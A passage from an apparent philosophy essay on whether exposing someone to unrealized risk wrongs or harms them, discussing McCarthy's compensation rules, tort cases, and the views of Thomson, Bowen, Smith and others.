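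| Nothing | −$100 | $0 | −$10 |
| Direct payment | −$90 | +$10 | $0 |
| Natural lottery | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The guarantee is in one respect the better deal, because it works even if Adam hates gambling.

The *risk proportionality* rule applies when any of several people could have caused a harm. If the victim suffers the harm, each of them pays compensation in proportion to his share of the total risk. The House of Lords did roughly this with the asbestos employers in *Barker*.

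McCarthy thinks the natural lottery should govern most risks, for practical reasons. With a risk of one in 10,000, direct payment would require about 10,000 times as many transactions as the lottery. It would also require everyone to know who had endangered whom, and by how much. Under the guarantee, nobody needs to know the probability, which McCarthy calls a "truly delightful feature." After the hospital leak, for example, direct payment would require the hospital to pay Ruth for a 0.25 risk or a 0.10 risk, depending on whether anyone had discovered the gene. A guarantee to pay for any illness the radiation causes would be the same whichever figure was used.

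The natural lottery still treats equally careless people very differently, since one may pay a fortune and another nothing. McCarthy's answer is that they faced the same expected bill. He defends punishing successful crimes more severely than failed attempts in the same way. Anyone who finds this too harsh on the unlucky could adopt a fourth rule, which Handfield and Pisciotta devised. In their example, each of ten drivers imposes a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver is liable for $10 per person endangered, or $90, whether or not he injures anyone, and the money goes only to drivers who are injured. The ten contributions total $900, which is the cost of the 4.5 injuries expected on average.

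### What the pattern of awards can show

A court applying the natural lottery rule would make the same orders as an ordinary negligence court. Ripstein's careless driver would still pay only the pedestrian he hit. On McCarthy's reading, each of the other 99 pedestrians held a guarantee that was worth £50 at the time and lapsed when the danger passed.

So the awards alone don't show whether the outcome-only view is correct or people have a right against risk. Courts would award the same sums if they thought a guarantee had already made up for the risk. McCarthy can't use the awards as evidence for his theory either.

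The guarantee exists on both views. If a careless driver owes damages to anyone he injures, then everyone he passes already has a conditional claim against him, with the same terms and value as McCarthy's. The guarantee is the ordinary duty to pay for injuries, described before anyone knows the outcome. A defender of the outcome-only view can accept all of McCarthy's arithmetic and say that it shows why nobody needs a right against risk to be properly compensated.

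A right against risk might not require compensation when it is infringed. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* rejects the thesis that infringing a right creates a duty to compensate, partly because the thesis causes difficulties when the infringer is blameless. If this rejection is correct, McCarthy loses a premise, but the argument from law also weakens, because a court's failure to award money would no longer be evidence that nobody's right had been infringed.

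McCarthy also has to explain why an injured person isn't owed compensation twice, once for the risk and once for the injury. He replies that only one right is involved, the right against risk, and that an act certain to injure someone imposes a risk with a probability of one. This avoids double counting, but it makes the injury itself oddly unimportant.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a case in which paying for risk instead of harm has an odd result. Ten million people live under flight paths and do not benefit from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by a falling aircraft part. Jeb, an Amish farmer, is hit and loses an arm, for which full compensation would be $500,000. One scheme pays that sum to each person hit. Another pays all ten million people 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Either scheme costs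 about $5 million and has an expected value of 50 cents per person. Endörfer argues that it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his 50 cents.

Endörfer's objection is aimed at a moral theory that assesses rules by their effect on each person's prospects, but it also applies to McCarthy, who measures compensation in the same way. McCarthy would prefer the first scheme in practice because it is easier to run. If sending everybody 50 cents became easier than that, it is hard to see how he could argue for paying Jeb instead. Most people think Jeb is owed the money because he lost an arm. This suggests that outcome harm has a moral importance that McCarthy's theory leaves out, though it doesn't show that the risk had none.

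### How well the theory fits the law

Handfield and Pisciotta mostly succeed in showing that McCarthy's theory is compatible with negligence law. The natural lottery rule explains why damages match the victim's loss, which Ripstein said no theory based on risk could do. Because the theory requires only that imposing a risk be wrongful, they can also accept Perry's conclusion that risk is not a harm.

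The theory fits other parts of the law less well. It has trouble explaining the traditional rule of contributory negligence, under which a claimant whose carelessness added even slightly to the risk recovered nothing. To match the law's standard of care, it also has to treat people who take reasonable care as imposing no risk, which Handfield and Pisciotta admit is something of a legal fiction. They leave aside Ripstein's broader complaint that risk would be a basis for liability found nowhere else in the law.

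Handfield and Pisciotta's main concession is that courts still require causation, even when they shift the burden of proof, as in *Summers*. They therefore grant that McCarthy's theory probably fits existing law less well than a simpler picture, on which negligence law repairs harms that people cause by infringing others' rights.

On the simpler picture, people must pay for the harm they cause when they infringe a right, and everyone has a right not to be exposed to certain kinds of risk. The driver who narrowly misses Adam has therefore infringed his right but owes him no money. The concession counts against McCarthy's account of compensation, but not against the claim that exposing someone to risk can wrong them. It therefore supports the outcome-only view less than it seems to. Goldberg and Zipursky would deny that people have a right against risk, but to do so they need their own account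 of the duty, which can't be derived from the awards.

Handfield and Pisciotta are more interested in using the theory as a moral standard for reforming the law. The useful cases for that purpose are those in which the guarantee fails.

### Incurable Cancer

In *Liability and risk* (1996), McCarthy criticized the usual rule that a person is liable only if he caused harm and, in most cases, was at fault. The article also introduced the case known as Incurable Cancer. Jones is visiting a hospital when scientists running an experiment accidentally expose her to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of developing a cancer that is always fatal. Nobody will know for some time whether she has it. If she doesn't, she can expect a long and happy life.

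Under the natural lottery rule, the scientists should wait and pay Jones if she falls ill. But no sum would make up for her death, so the guarantee doesn't leave her as well off in both outcomes, and the argument for it fails. Yet before the accident she might have accepted the risk for a price. Suppose her added chance of cancer is one in 10,000 and she would have agreed to bear it for $5,000. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that paying her that amount now would, in some sense, compensate her. They acknowledge that buying someone's agreement beforehand may differ from paying her afterward for something she never agreed to.

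In this case, a law based on McCarthy's theory would depart from existing law, which would give Jones nothing for the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta say that anyone who thinks she should get something has a reason to prefer the theory.

That reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose 10,000 people are in Jones's position and one of them will die. Someone who cares only about outcome harm could also favour paying everyone $5,000, because that is the only way to get the victim any money while she can still enjoy it. The other 9,999 would lose nothing and would be paid only because nobody can tell them apart from her, whereas on McCarthy's theory each of the 10,000 is owed the money in her own right.

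To separate these explanations, suppose the scientists haven't yet paid when a perfect test shows that Jones will never develop the cancer. They still owe her $5,000 if the debt was for the exposure, but nothing if it was an advance against a possible death. The legal scholar Glen Robinson wanted courts to award damages for risk, but according to Vincent, in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, he meant them only for risks that were still a threat, not for those already known not to have led to harm. He would therefore have said that the scientists owe Jones nothing. Many people who sympathize with her would probably agree, in which case their sympathy gives little support to a right to compensation for pure risk.

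Vincent also disputes Robinson's claim that existing cases already supported Robinson's position. In one of them, *Sindell*, a woman injured by a drug her mother had taken couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court divided liability among the manufacturers by market share. In both *Sindell* and *Summers*, someone had certainly suffered a loss and the only doubt was who had caused it, whereas it is uncertain whether Jones will suffer any loss. That distinction seems right, so these cases support dividing liability for an injury but not compensating Jones before she has one.

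Perhaps Jones has already lost part of her chance of survival. Ripstein distinguishes losing a chance from being exposed to a risk, but Handfield and Pisciotta can't see the difference. Burning someone's lottery ticket deprives him of a chance of the jackpot, and it equally exposes him to the risk of not getting it. Vincent tries to find a difference by imagining a room with four doors, one leading to safety and the others to lions. The safe door and two of the others are unlocked. Locking the safe door reduces the occupant's chance of choosing it from one in three to zero, so he is bound to meet a lion if he leaves. Unlocking the fourth door instead lowers his chance to one in four, but he could still escape. These cases do differ, but the difference is between losing *all* of a chance and losing part of it. Jones still has most of hers, so calling her risk a lost chance doesn't make it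 the kind of loss Vincent requires.

### A carcinogen that nobody can trace

Death makes the guarantee worthless in Incurable Cancer. In another of Handfield and Pisciotta's examples, the problem is proving who was harmed. A company carelessly exposes people to a chemical that raises their chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. If it exposes 1,000 people, about 150 will develop cancer, but about 100 of them would have developed it anyway. The chemical causes about a third of the cases, but no test can identify which ones.

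A claimant normally has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, as Voyiakis notes in *Causation and opportunity in tort*. Each of the 150 can show only a one-in-three chance that the company caused her illness, so all of them lose. If each cancer is a loss equivalent to $90,000, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Who receives money | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural lottery, with ordinary proof of causation | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
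| Natural lottery, if the cases could be told apart | The 50 whom the chemical made ill | $90,000 | $4.5 million |
| Risk proportionality | All 150 with cancer | $30,000 | $4.5 million |
| Direct payment | All 1,000 exposed | $4,500 | $4.5 million |

A guarantee that nobody can collect on is worth nothing, so by McCarthy's standard the ordinary rule leaves all 1,000 people uncompensated. His theory explains why this is unfair and offers two remedies. But the result is just as objectionable on the outcome-only view, because the company has given 50 people cancer and paid none of them. That view can also support proportional payments, for the same reason as with the hundred patients in Gregg's position.

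The two explanations give different results when, by luck, no one is harmed. Suppose the company exposed only 20 people and none of them develops cancer. It owes nothing under risk proportionality, which also requires payment only after a harm, but direct payment would have it owe the 20 people a total of $90,000. Someone who believes in a right against risk can defend that debt, but the outcome-only view can't justify it. The original example is persuasive mostly because of the 50 cancers, and without them it is far less obvious that the company should pay anyone.

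### An unspoken guarantee

In everyday cases, then, McCarthy's theory depends on an unspoken guarantee that most of its holders never hear about. Their ignorance alone doesn't defeat the theory, since a child whose parents have insured her is covered even if she has never heard of insurance. But her parents know about the policy and will make the claim. Someone who falls ill twenty years after an exposure she never noticed has nobody to claim for her and won't know whom to sue.

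McCarthy's argument requires a guarantee of payment, as well as a duty to pay. He says the exposed person is fully compensated if the person who endangered her is guaranteed to comply, but he admits that people who impose risks are "certainly not guaranteed to comply". Suppose Adam faces a one-in-ten risk of losing $100, but has only a 60% chance of collecting if he does. His expected uncompensated loss is 0.1 × 0.4 × $100, or $4. To leave him no worse off in expectation, someone would have to give him $4 now or guarantee that he could collect.

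Suppose two drivers pass Adam equally carelessly, one fully insured and the other penniless and uninsured. Both have a duty to pay if they hit him, and both miss. Only the insured driver left Adam's prospects as they were. McCarthy's precise formulation doesn't distinguish them, because it requires only that each driver be subject to a rule that *would* compensate Adam fully if the driver were certain to obey it. He rightly observes that people can also default on direct payments, but a person who never receives her $10 is still owed it, whereas the penniless driver who misses Adam hasn't failed to pay anything.

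McCarthy could say that the duty to pay for any harm is enough, but then it is hard to see what Adam has received from a man with no money. Or he could say that ability to pay matters, but then the uninsured driver owes Adam something even though he did not hit him. Negligence law recognizes no such debt, so on this version negligence law no longer answers for every risk. The second option seems to fit the idea of compensation better, but it gives up part of the match with existing law that made the theory attractive.

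Even a fully funded guarantee might be the wrong kind of response. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, distinguishes repairing a harm from righting a wrong, and imagines a bully who repeatedly violates someone's rights and pays in full every time, treating the payments as a price. On Hayenhjelm's account, compensation rights a wrong only if it expresses regret and an intention not to do the same thing again, and a promise of money made before any harm has occurred can't do that. McCarthy doesn't claim that paying makes a risk permissible, so he can still condemn the bully. But if Hayenhjelm is right, people might be owed more than having their prospects restored, and those who were exposed but not hurt could still be owed an apology, separate from any compensation the injured receive.

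Roulette is a particularly bad case for the guarantee. If the gun had fired, Target might well have died, and no payment from Shooter could have made up for that. By McCarthy's own reasoning, the natural lottery doesn't compensate her, so Shooter should pay her directly, as the scientists should pay Jones. But while Jones might have accepted money for a tiny risk, few people would accept any sum for a one-in-six chance of being shot. Neither rule gives Target full compensation. If she does have a claim against Shooter, the law hasn't satisfied it, and money may not be able to.

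## From "not a harm" to "not a wrong"

If Perry and Bowen are right, Shooter's game cost Target nothing. Whether Target still has a complaint depends on how harm and wrong are connected. Spelled out, the outcome-only view's argument would be:

1. Unrealized risk does not harm the person exposed to it.
2. One person wrongs another only by harming her.
3. So exposing someone to an unrealized risk does not wrong her.

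The broken promise to turn a pirouette already counts against the second step, or bridging premise, and there are stronger counterexamples. The premise still has some appeal, because most familiar wrongs, such as assault and fraud, leave somebody worse off, and a complaint from a person who has lost nothing can sound fussy.

### Wrongs that cost the victim nothing

In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) imagines that she is bored in a library and kisses a young man on the back of the neck. The kiss does him no harm, but Thomson holds that it infringes a claim of his, meaning a right that he has against her in particular. She calls this kind of bodily intrusion trespass, and points out that it can happen to someone who is asleep or in a coma and never finds out.

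Treating the insult as the harm doesn't save the bridging premise, because the insult can't be what makes the kiss an infringement. Someone who never learns of the kiss doesn't feel insulted, and many insults infringe no one's rights. If Thomson has told her neighbour how much she dislikes plastic garden ornaments, and he lines his path with pink flamingos, he insults her without infringing her rights, because the path is his.

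Thomson also argues that claims against bodily intrusion are fundamental. If a man had a right to his shoes but no right over his own neck, anyone who wanted the shoes could wring his neck until he handed them over.

Secret betrayal is a less clear-cut test. Suppose a man tells his brother in confidence that he once went to prison, and the brother repeats it at a dinner abroad to strangers who soon forget it. The man never finds out, and nobody treats him differently. His brother has surely wronged him. A defender of the bridging premise can say that the brother also harmed him, because a person's life goes better if the people he trusts are loyal. But a believer in risk harm uses the same view of well-being to say that Target's night was bad for her.

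The defender would then need Bowen's distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. People may want loyalty for its own sake and safety only as a means of avoiding injury. One could treat the kiss the same way if people want control over their own bodies for its own sake. But "harm" would then cover almost everything a person has a right to, and the bridging premise would be close to true by definition.

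It seems better to give up the premise. Doing so doesn't yet show that Shooter wronged Target, because people might have rights over their bodies, property, promises and secrets but no further right not to be put at risk by others.

### Where Perry stands

Perry accepts only the first half of the phrase "neither harmed nor wronged". His own pirouette example shows that he rejects the premise linking "not a harm" to "not a wrong", and the same 2003 essay allows for rights that protect people's interest in not being put at risk.

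Perry returned to the subject in "Torts, Rights, and Risk", a 2014 chapter in Oberdiek's *Philosophical Foundations of the Law of Torts*. Bowen cites the chapter, along with McCarthy's work, for the idea that Target has a stringent right against Shooter. Its section headings are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. One section covers risk, harm and rights together, and the next is on "Harm and Fundamental Moral Rights", which may mean that the basic right is against injury and any right against risk derives from it. That would match what Perry said about interests in 2003.

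Handfield and Pisciotta count Perry among the critics of ideas close to McCarthy's, but that dispute is about whether risk can be the basis of liability in negligence. Someone can reject risk-based liability and still accept a right against risk. Perry denies that risk is a harm and allows that people can have rights against it, but how far he thinks those rights extend is less certain. Adar and a different Perry say more explicitly that anyone who exposes another person to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk wrongs that person, whatever the consequences.

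### Thomson's case against the right

Thomson rejects the bridging premise too, but she also rejects the Risk Thesis, which she discussed under that name seven years before McCarthy defended it. She admits the thesis would be useful. In one of her examples, a landowner throws a log into the public road, and a man who walks to work that way every morning sees it in time and doesn't trip. The landowner seems to have acted wrongly, and a right against risk would explain why.

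Her first worry is that too many people would have a complaint. Two other people use the road now and then. A third is in Hong Kong, but he might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. If the landowner infringed the rights of all these people, he also infringed the rights of everyone else in the world who could have got there.

One could limit the right to high risks, which Thomson calls the High-Risk Thesis. She asks how high a risk has to be, and adds that the log case involves no single harm to measure, because the walker might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck. She concludes that the risk has no definite size.

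That conclusion seems too quick, because a risk of several different harms still has an expected harm. Suppose an act carries a 1 in 100 chance of a bruise (1 unit of harm), a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken arm (50 units), and a 1 in a million chance of death (10,000 units). The expected harm is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.01, or 0.07 units. The real figures may be hard to find, but we would also need them under a theory without rights if we judged acts by how dangerous they are.

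Thomson's better argument is that we can condemn Russian roulette without appealing to the right. If she plays it on a man who never finds out, she acts wrongly because she imposes a high risk of harm on him and nothing in the circumstances justifies it. This explanation doesn't depend on any claim of his. In the log case, she relies mainly on the fact that throwing logs into the road is illegal. She sees nothing wrong with throwing a log onto a stretch of road that the town has set aside for dumping, even if the same man chooses to walk there every day.

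This explains why the act is wrong, but it leaves out the special position of the person in danger. On Thomson's own account, if someone has a claim against an act, others should get her release before doing it, unless they have a good reason not to ask. A circus knife-thrower needs the consent of the assistant who stands against the board, and the audience can't give it for her. Suppose he throws a knife past her without asking, while she is adjusting her costume, and misses as he intended. If only the danger mattered, it would be hard to see why her agreement, and nobody else's, could have made the throw acceptable. Thomson could reply that consent is one of the circumstances that can justify a risk, like a medical emergency. But only the assistant can give this consent, just as only the person who holds a claim can release others from it.

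### Hurd on risk and negligence

Heidi Hurd, an American legal theorist, objects that it is circular to call the risk of a wrong a wrong. We can't tell which risks are wrongs until we know what the wrongs are, but the list of wrongs already includes the risks. The definition also seems to start a regress, since risking a wrong would be a wrong, risking *that* would be another, and so on.

The objection works against a definition that explains wrongs in terms of wrongs. The Risk Thesis, however, concerns risks of *harm*, and one can say what a broken arm is without mentioning wrongs. The regress also disappears, because a risk of a risk is just a smaller risk. If Shooter rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether to play, Target's chance of being shot would be 1/10 × 1/6, or one in 60. Shooter would have exposed her to that one risk of injury, with no separate wrong at each stage.

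In "Finding No Fault with Negligence", her chapter in Oberdiek's collection, Hurd looks for the fault of a negligent person in his action, in earlier risky actions, in his failure to pay attention, in defects of body or mind, and in poor character. These are mostly possible grounds for blaming him. If the search fails, a man who absent-mindedly leaves a gas tap open may not deserve blame. But Shooter knew what she was doing, and whether she deserves blame is in any case a separate question from whether Target has a complaint. Hurd's argument about circularity therefore supports the outcome-only view more strongly than her doubts about negligence do.

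### Rights that one may infringe

Thomson's man in Hong Kong illustrates a serious worry that a right against risk would interfere with ordinary life. Steigleder, who wants an ethics based on rights, concedes that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict people's freedom of action and require fundamental changes to society. A driver who passes 500 pedestrians on the way to work slightly endangers each of them and can't ask them all for permission.

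McCarthy answers that this follows only if rights are absolute, meaning that it is never permissible to infringe them. A man who takes his absent neighbour's medicine to save his own life infringes her right but acts permissibly. Taking it would have been impermissible if he had wanted it only for a little pleasure, or if she had needed it to stay alive. It would explain nothing to say that she had only a right that nobody take her medicine *impermissibly*, because we would already need to know when taking it is permissible.

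McCarthy therefore adopts an idea from Thomson's own theory of rights. Roughly, it is permissible to infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who has the right. For risks, he measures the burden by expected harm. A 0.1 probability of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 0.01 probability of a hundred-unit harm, and each is as great as the certainty of a one-unit harm:

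0.1 × 10 = 0.01 × 100 = 1 × 1 = 1

If someone faces a 0.1 probability of a ten-unit harm and a 0.1 probability of a twenty-unit harm, and can't suffer both, the burden is 1 + 2, or 3 units. The larger the burden, the greater the benefit needed to justify it. Ordinary driving burdens each pedestrian so little that its everyday benefits justify it. Speeding usually isn't justified, though it may be when someone needs to reach a hospital. In normal circumstances, no benefit would justify exposing a person to high levels of radiation.

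None of this requires risk to be a harm, since the burden concerns a person's prospects and not how she ends up. McCarthy assumes that an act's permissibility depends on its expected consequences, though he admits that there is a lot to be said for making it depend on the actual ones. But defenders of the outcome-only view can't easily use that alternative against him, because they would then have to condemn Shooter's act without pointing to the death it might have caused.

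McCarthy also thinks a right against risk explains why people may use force to stop Shooter but not to stop someone from being rude. On his account, force is a proportionate response to an impermissible infringement of rights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since anyone who knocks the revolver out of Shooter's hand is trying to prevent a death, and the outcome-only view can approve of that.

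### The Sunday drive and the million-chamber revolver

In McCarthy's next example, he goes for a drive in the country every Sunday for pleasure, imposing a one-in-a-million risk of death on someone who lives near the road. That seems permissible. Suppose he would get equal pleasure from playing Russian roulette on the same person, using a gun with a million chambers and one bullet. Many people would think this impermissible, although the burden and the benefit are the same.

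McCarthy suggests they are responding to his intentions. On a familiar view, a bad outcome is harder to justify if one intends it than if one merely foresees it. The driver knows he creates a risk, but the risk isn't part of his reason for driving, whereas in roulette it seems to be the point of the game.

Two cases from Martin Smith cast doubt on this explanation. In the first, a man with a broken toaster is offered a slice of toast if he plays a very low-risk game of Russian roulette on his neighbour. He only wants the toast, but playing for that reason would be hardly any better than playing for the thrill. In the second, a man with a working toaster doesn't want toast. He switches it on because there is a minute chance that it will start a fire and kill his neighbour. His motive is nasty, but it would be absurd to break his fingers to stop him. So the moral difference between the toaster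 and the revolver remains when the intentions are reversed.

Smith also finds it jarring that a right could count for so little that a wish for toast outweighs it. McCarthy thinks this sort of worry may be left over from the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. He adds that people probably don't take tiny risks to large numbers of people seriously enough.

To support this, he compares two ways of getting rid of a poisonous chemical. Tipping it into a pond would expose one neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Pouring it into a river would expose a million people to a 1 in a million risk each. The expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and 1 for the river, and if the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that somebody will die from the chemical in the river. Yet if only risks above, say, 1 in 500,000 infringe rights, using the pond infringes one person's right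 and using the river infringes nobody's. McCarthy prefers to count every risk, however small, as an infringement, so that using the river infringes a million people's rights.

### What could easily have happened

Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, bases Target's right on her well-being without claiming that she suffered any harm. He starts from the interest theory of rights, on which a person has a right when her well-being is important enough to place someone else under a duty. Roulette is awkward for this theory because Target fares equally well whether or not Shooter plays. So is the case of an airline attendant who dislikes a passenger and refuses to let her board a plane that then crashes, killing everyone on it. The passenger is better off because of the attendant's spite, but Bowen thinks that she too would feel wronged.

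Bowen's solution is to consider what could easily have happened. He borrows an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. One ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither is moving, but a slight breath of wind would knock the second ball off, so only the first is safe. Bowen proposes that rights keep people's well-being safe in this sense. Under his Safety Condition, a person has a right against an act only if there is a close possible world (a situation that could easily have come about) in which the act leaves her sufficiently worse off than if the agent had refrained.

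In the actual world, Shooter plays and Target is unhurt. In a close world, Shooter does the same things, but the chamber that fires is loaded, and Target dies. In a third world, Shooter doesn't play. Compared with the third world, Target fares no worse in the actual world but far worse in the close one, which is enough to satisfy the condition. For the passenger, the relevant comparison is with a close world in which she boards and the plane lands safely.

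Beth's blank round is a harder test. If she took it from a box of live rounds and blanks, she could easily have killed Adam. If every round in the house was a blank, there is probably no close world in which he dies, so the condition gives him no right against what she did. Anyone who thinks Beth still wronged him has to appeal to her evidence or her attitude. Bowen has doubts about basing rights on evidence, partly because a person's rights would then change whenever new evidence became available to someone else.

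The condition can also seem too easy to satisfy. A driver who passes a cyclist with a metre to spare could easily have hit her, yet most such drivers wrong nobody. Bowen answers this kind of objection by saying that the condition is necessary for a right but not sufficient, since other considerations, such as whether the agent intends the harm, also matter. So the Safety Condition shows how Target could have a right without having suffered a harm, but we would still need something like McCarthy's sliding scale to distinguish Shooter from the driver.

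Bowen himself has a doubt about pure risk. He asks how much he would pay to avoid a possibility he knew would not come about, and answers "Little, if anything." Rowe said something similar about the guardian and the lottery machine. Bowen suggests that a close possibility might cease to matter to people's rights once they know it isn't actual. If Shooter had seen on an X-ray that the bullet was in another chamber, she might have infringed no right against risk. That seems reasonable, though it makes rights depend partly on what people know.

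### Harm that needs no explanation

Smith thinks the trouble with low-risk roulette comes from measuring risk only by probability. Suppose someone hides one bullet among 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks one at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping neighbour. The chance of a shot is one in 600,000. But if the gun did go off, that would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be somewhere and it was as normal for it to be in that chamber as in any other. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, there would have to be a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak.

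Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs this kind of explanation. More formally, he ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. If the neighbour dies in some of the most normal worlds in which a person performs an act, his death has an abnormality of zero and the risk is as high as it can be. If the most normal worlds in which he dies are seven ranks further out, the abnormality is seven and the risk is much lower. Smith proposes that people have a right against an act if the abnormality of their being harmed is below some threshold. An ordinary Sunday drive would presumably infringe nobody's right, since a fatal crash calls for an explanation.

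The proposal also deals with the river. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to die, there must be some particular person whose death would be normal, so a high risk to the group can't consist only of low risks to its members, as it can with probabilities. But suppose high fences and heavy penalties keep people away from the water, so that anyone who drinks it has done something unusual. If the water were also more likely to kill anyone who drank it, each person downstream could still have a one-in-a-million risk.

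| Act | Risk to each person | Right infringed, on McCarthy's view? | If only risks above 1 in 500,000 count? | On Smith's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making toast | Less than one in a billion | Yes, but permissibly | No | No |
| Ordinary Russian roulette | 1 in 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roulette with 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical in an open river | 1 in a million | Yes | No | Yes |
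| Chemical in a fenced river | 1 in a million | Yes | No | No |

Smith's account gives the most natural results in the first four rows. Its result in the last row is harder to accept, because pouring the chemical into the fenced river would infringe nobody's right even though it would probably kill someone. Smith accepts this, and says that anyone who still thinks the river must be worse than the pond should not try to derive that judgement from individual rights alone. He mentions the option of recognizing rights against both kinds of high risk, but this wouldn't help here, because each person's probability of harm is also below the threshold.

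Smith tentatively suggests that normalcy matters to rights because it affects responsibility. If making toast leads to a fatal fire, the death is partly due to circumstances that the person making it didn't know about and couldn't control. But if a revolver goes off during a game of roulette, the player is fully responsible, however many revolvers there were. Smith says this explanation is only partial, but it connects the right to responsibility, which people already care about.

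Other philosophers say the wrong is a loss of autonomy, a lack of security against other people's choices, or domination, meaning one person's unchecked power over another.

### Whether the wrong is less serious without a harm

Rowe holds that imposing a risk is less objectionable if the risk isn't also a harm. So even if pure risks are wrongs, a defender of the outcome-only view may still be able to argue that they are fairly minor ones.

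Whether that is so depends partly on whether risk was being counted as a further harm to begin with. If death is a harm of 60 units, Target's one-in-six chance of dying is an expected harm of 10. If being at risk were a further harm of 10, Shooter would need enough good to outweigh 20 units rather than 10. Rowe is therefore right that rejecting risk harm weakens the objection, and for activities whose benefits barely outweigh their dangers, this could decide whether they are permissible. But McCarthy's case against Shooter is unaffected, because he never included a risk harm and the remaining 10 units are the whole burden as he measured it.

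The seriousness of a wrong doesn't always depend on how much harm it did, either. If a man sexually assaults an unconscious woman who isn't injured and never finds out, he wrongs her far more seriously than someone who carelessly bruises her arm. If harmless wrongs can be that serious, showing that Shooter's game was harmless doesn't show that it was a minor wrong. We can better judge its seriousness by Shooter's willingness to risk Target's life for so little gain.

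## How risk can guide action if only outcomes matter

Shooter didn't know that the chamber was empty when she pulled the trigger. People rarely know how each option would turn out when they are deciding what to do, so anyone who thinks that only outcomes matter needs something else to base the decision on, and the obvious candidate is the probability of each outcome.

Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, distinguishes between two levels at which risk might matter, "the level of action", where people compare options, and the level of worlds, which are complete ways things might turn out. If the only difference between two policies is that one gives somebody a higher risk of early death, that is normally a reason to choose the other. It doesn't follow that a life with more risk went worse than another life with the same length and experiences.

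A person who uses risk in this way can compare options by their expected harm, adding up each possible harm *h* multiplied by its probability *p*:

expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

Suppose a doctor can treat an infection with either of two drugs, which are equally likely to cure it. The first has a 1% chance of killing the patient, and the second has a 20% chance of making him permanently deaf. If death counts as 60 units of harm and deafness as 10, the expected harm is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 for the first drug and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the second. The doctor prescribes the first drug and the patient dies. Tests later show that the second would not have harmed him.

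The doctor chose correctly because the option had the lower expected harm, even though it turned out 60 units worse. On the outcome-only view, the patient suffered a harm of 60, not 60.6, because the risk itself does not count as harm. If he had lived, he would have suffered no harm.

The doctor's probabilities are epistemic, meaning that they depend on the doctor's evidence. That is a reason to doubt that they are harms, but it makes them better suited to guiding action, because people can act only on the evidence they have.

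American courts sometimes use a similar calculation, the Hand formula, to decide whether a defendant was negligent. Under it, a precaution is worth taking if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an injury, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. According to *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Ford defended one of its car designs by arguing that a safety feature would have cost $137 million and prevented only $49.5 million of harm, but the jury found it negligent anyway. Simons, in *Negligence*, calls the same case, the Ford Pinto, mythical, and gives the details as $11 a car for 12.5 million cars, to prevent 180 deaths by burning and 180 serious burn injuries. On these figures, the expected harm was about $4 a car.

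Many people find that calculation repellent, but they can object to it without believing that risk is itself a harm. They may think it put too low a price on each death. At $1 million each, the 180 deaths alone would have justified spending the $137 million.

Someone who cares only about outcomes can also refuse to judge options by expected value alone. A policy that is certain to kill one person and a policy with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people have the same expected number of deaths, yet many people would try harder to avoid the second. Health economists usually judge uncertain treatments by their expected cost per year of healthy life, and Thoma (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, argues for moving beyond this risk-neutral approach. Giving extra weight to catastrophes is a way of weighing possible outcomes, so it doesn't require counting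 risk itself as a loss.

### Judging by hindsight or by foresight

The outcome-only view has two versions, which disagree about whether a risky act can be wrong when no harm follows. On the *hindsight version*, an act is wrong only if it leads to harm, and risk bears on whether the agent was prudent and how much she is to blame. On the *foresight version*, expected harm determines what she ought to do, but she wrongs nobody unless harm follows.

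| | Hindsight version | Foresight version |
|---|---|---|
| Before Shooter pulls the trigger | There is a one-in-six chance that pulling it will be wrong | She ought not to pull it |
| After a click | She did nothing wrong, but she was reckless and deserves blame | She acted wrongly, but she wronged nobody |
| After a shot | She acted wrongly and wronged Target | She acted wrongly and wronged Target |

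Under the hindsight version, Shooter can tell only how likely she is to act wrongly, but she needs to know whether to pull the trigger. Its defenders can reply that a decent person wouldn't take a one-in-six chance of doing something terrible for the sake of a game. That is good advice, but it requires weighing how bad the possible wrong would be against how likely it is, so the defenders are still relying on expected harm.

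Defenders of the hindsight version also have to blame Shooter for an act that they don't think was wrong. This is coherent, since a man who gives his wife what he believes is poison deserves blame even if it turns out to be the medicine she needed. Still, after the click, Shooter could say that she had done nothing wrong, and the defenders would have to agree.

Self-defence raises a further problem. Suppose Target wakes and sees the revolver. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, cites an essay in which Thomson allowed one person to break another's arm to protect her rights only if she *knows* he will otherwise infringe them. Target knows only that there is a one-in-six chance of a shot. If Shooter does nothing wrong unless the gun fires, five times out of six Target would be breaking the arm of someone who was about to do nothing wrong.

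The foresight version avoids these problems because its verdict on the act is the same before and after the outcome is known. Its drawback is that Target has no special complaint if the gun only clicks, even though Shooter ought not to pull the trigger precisely because she might kill Target. Other duties work this way too. For example, a charity manager who wastes donations acts wrongly even though no particular person had a claim to the money. But the manager's duty isn't owed to anyone in particular partly because nobody can say who would have received the help, whereas in Roulette we know the gun was pointed at Target.

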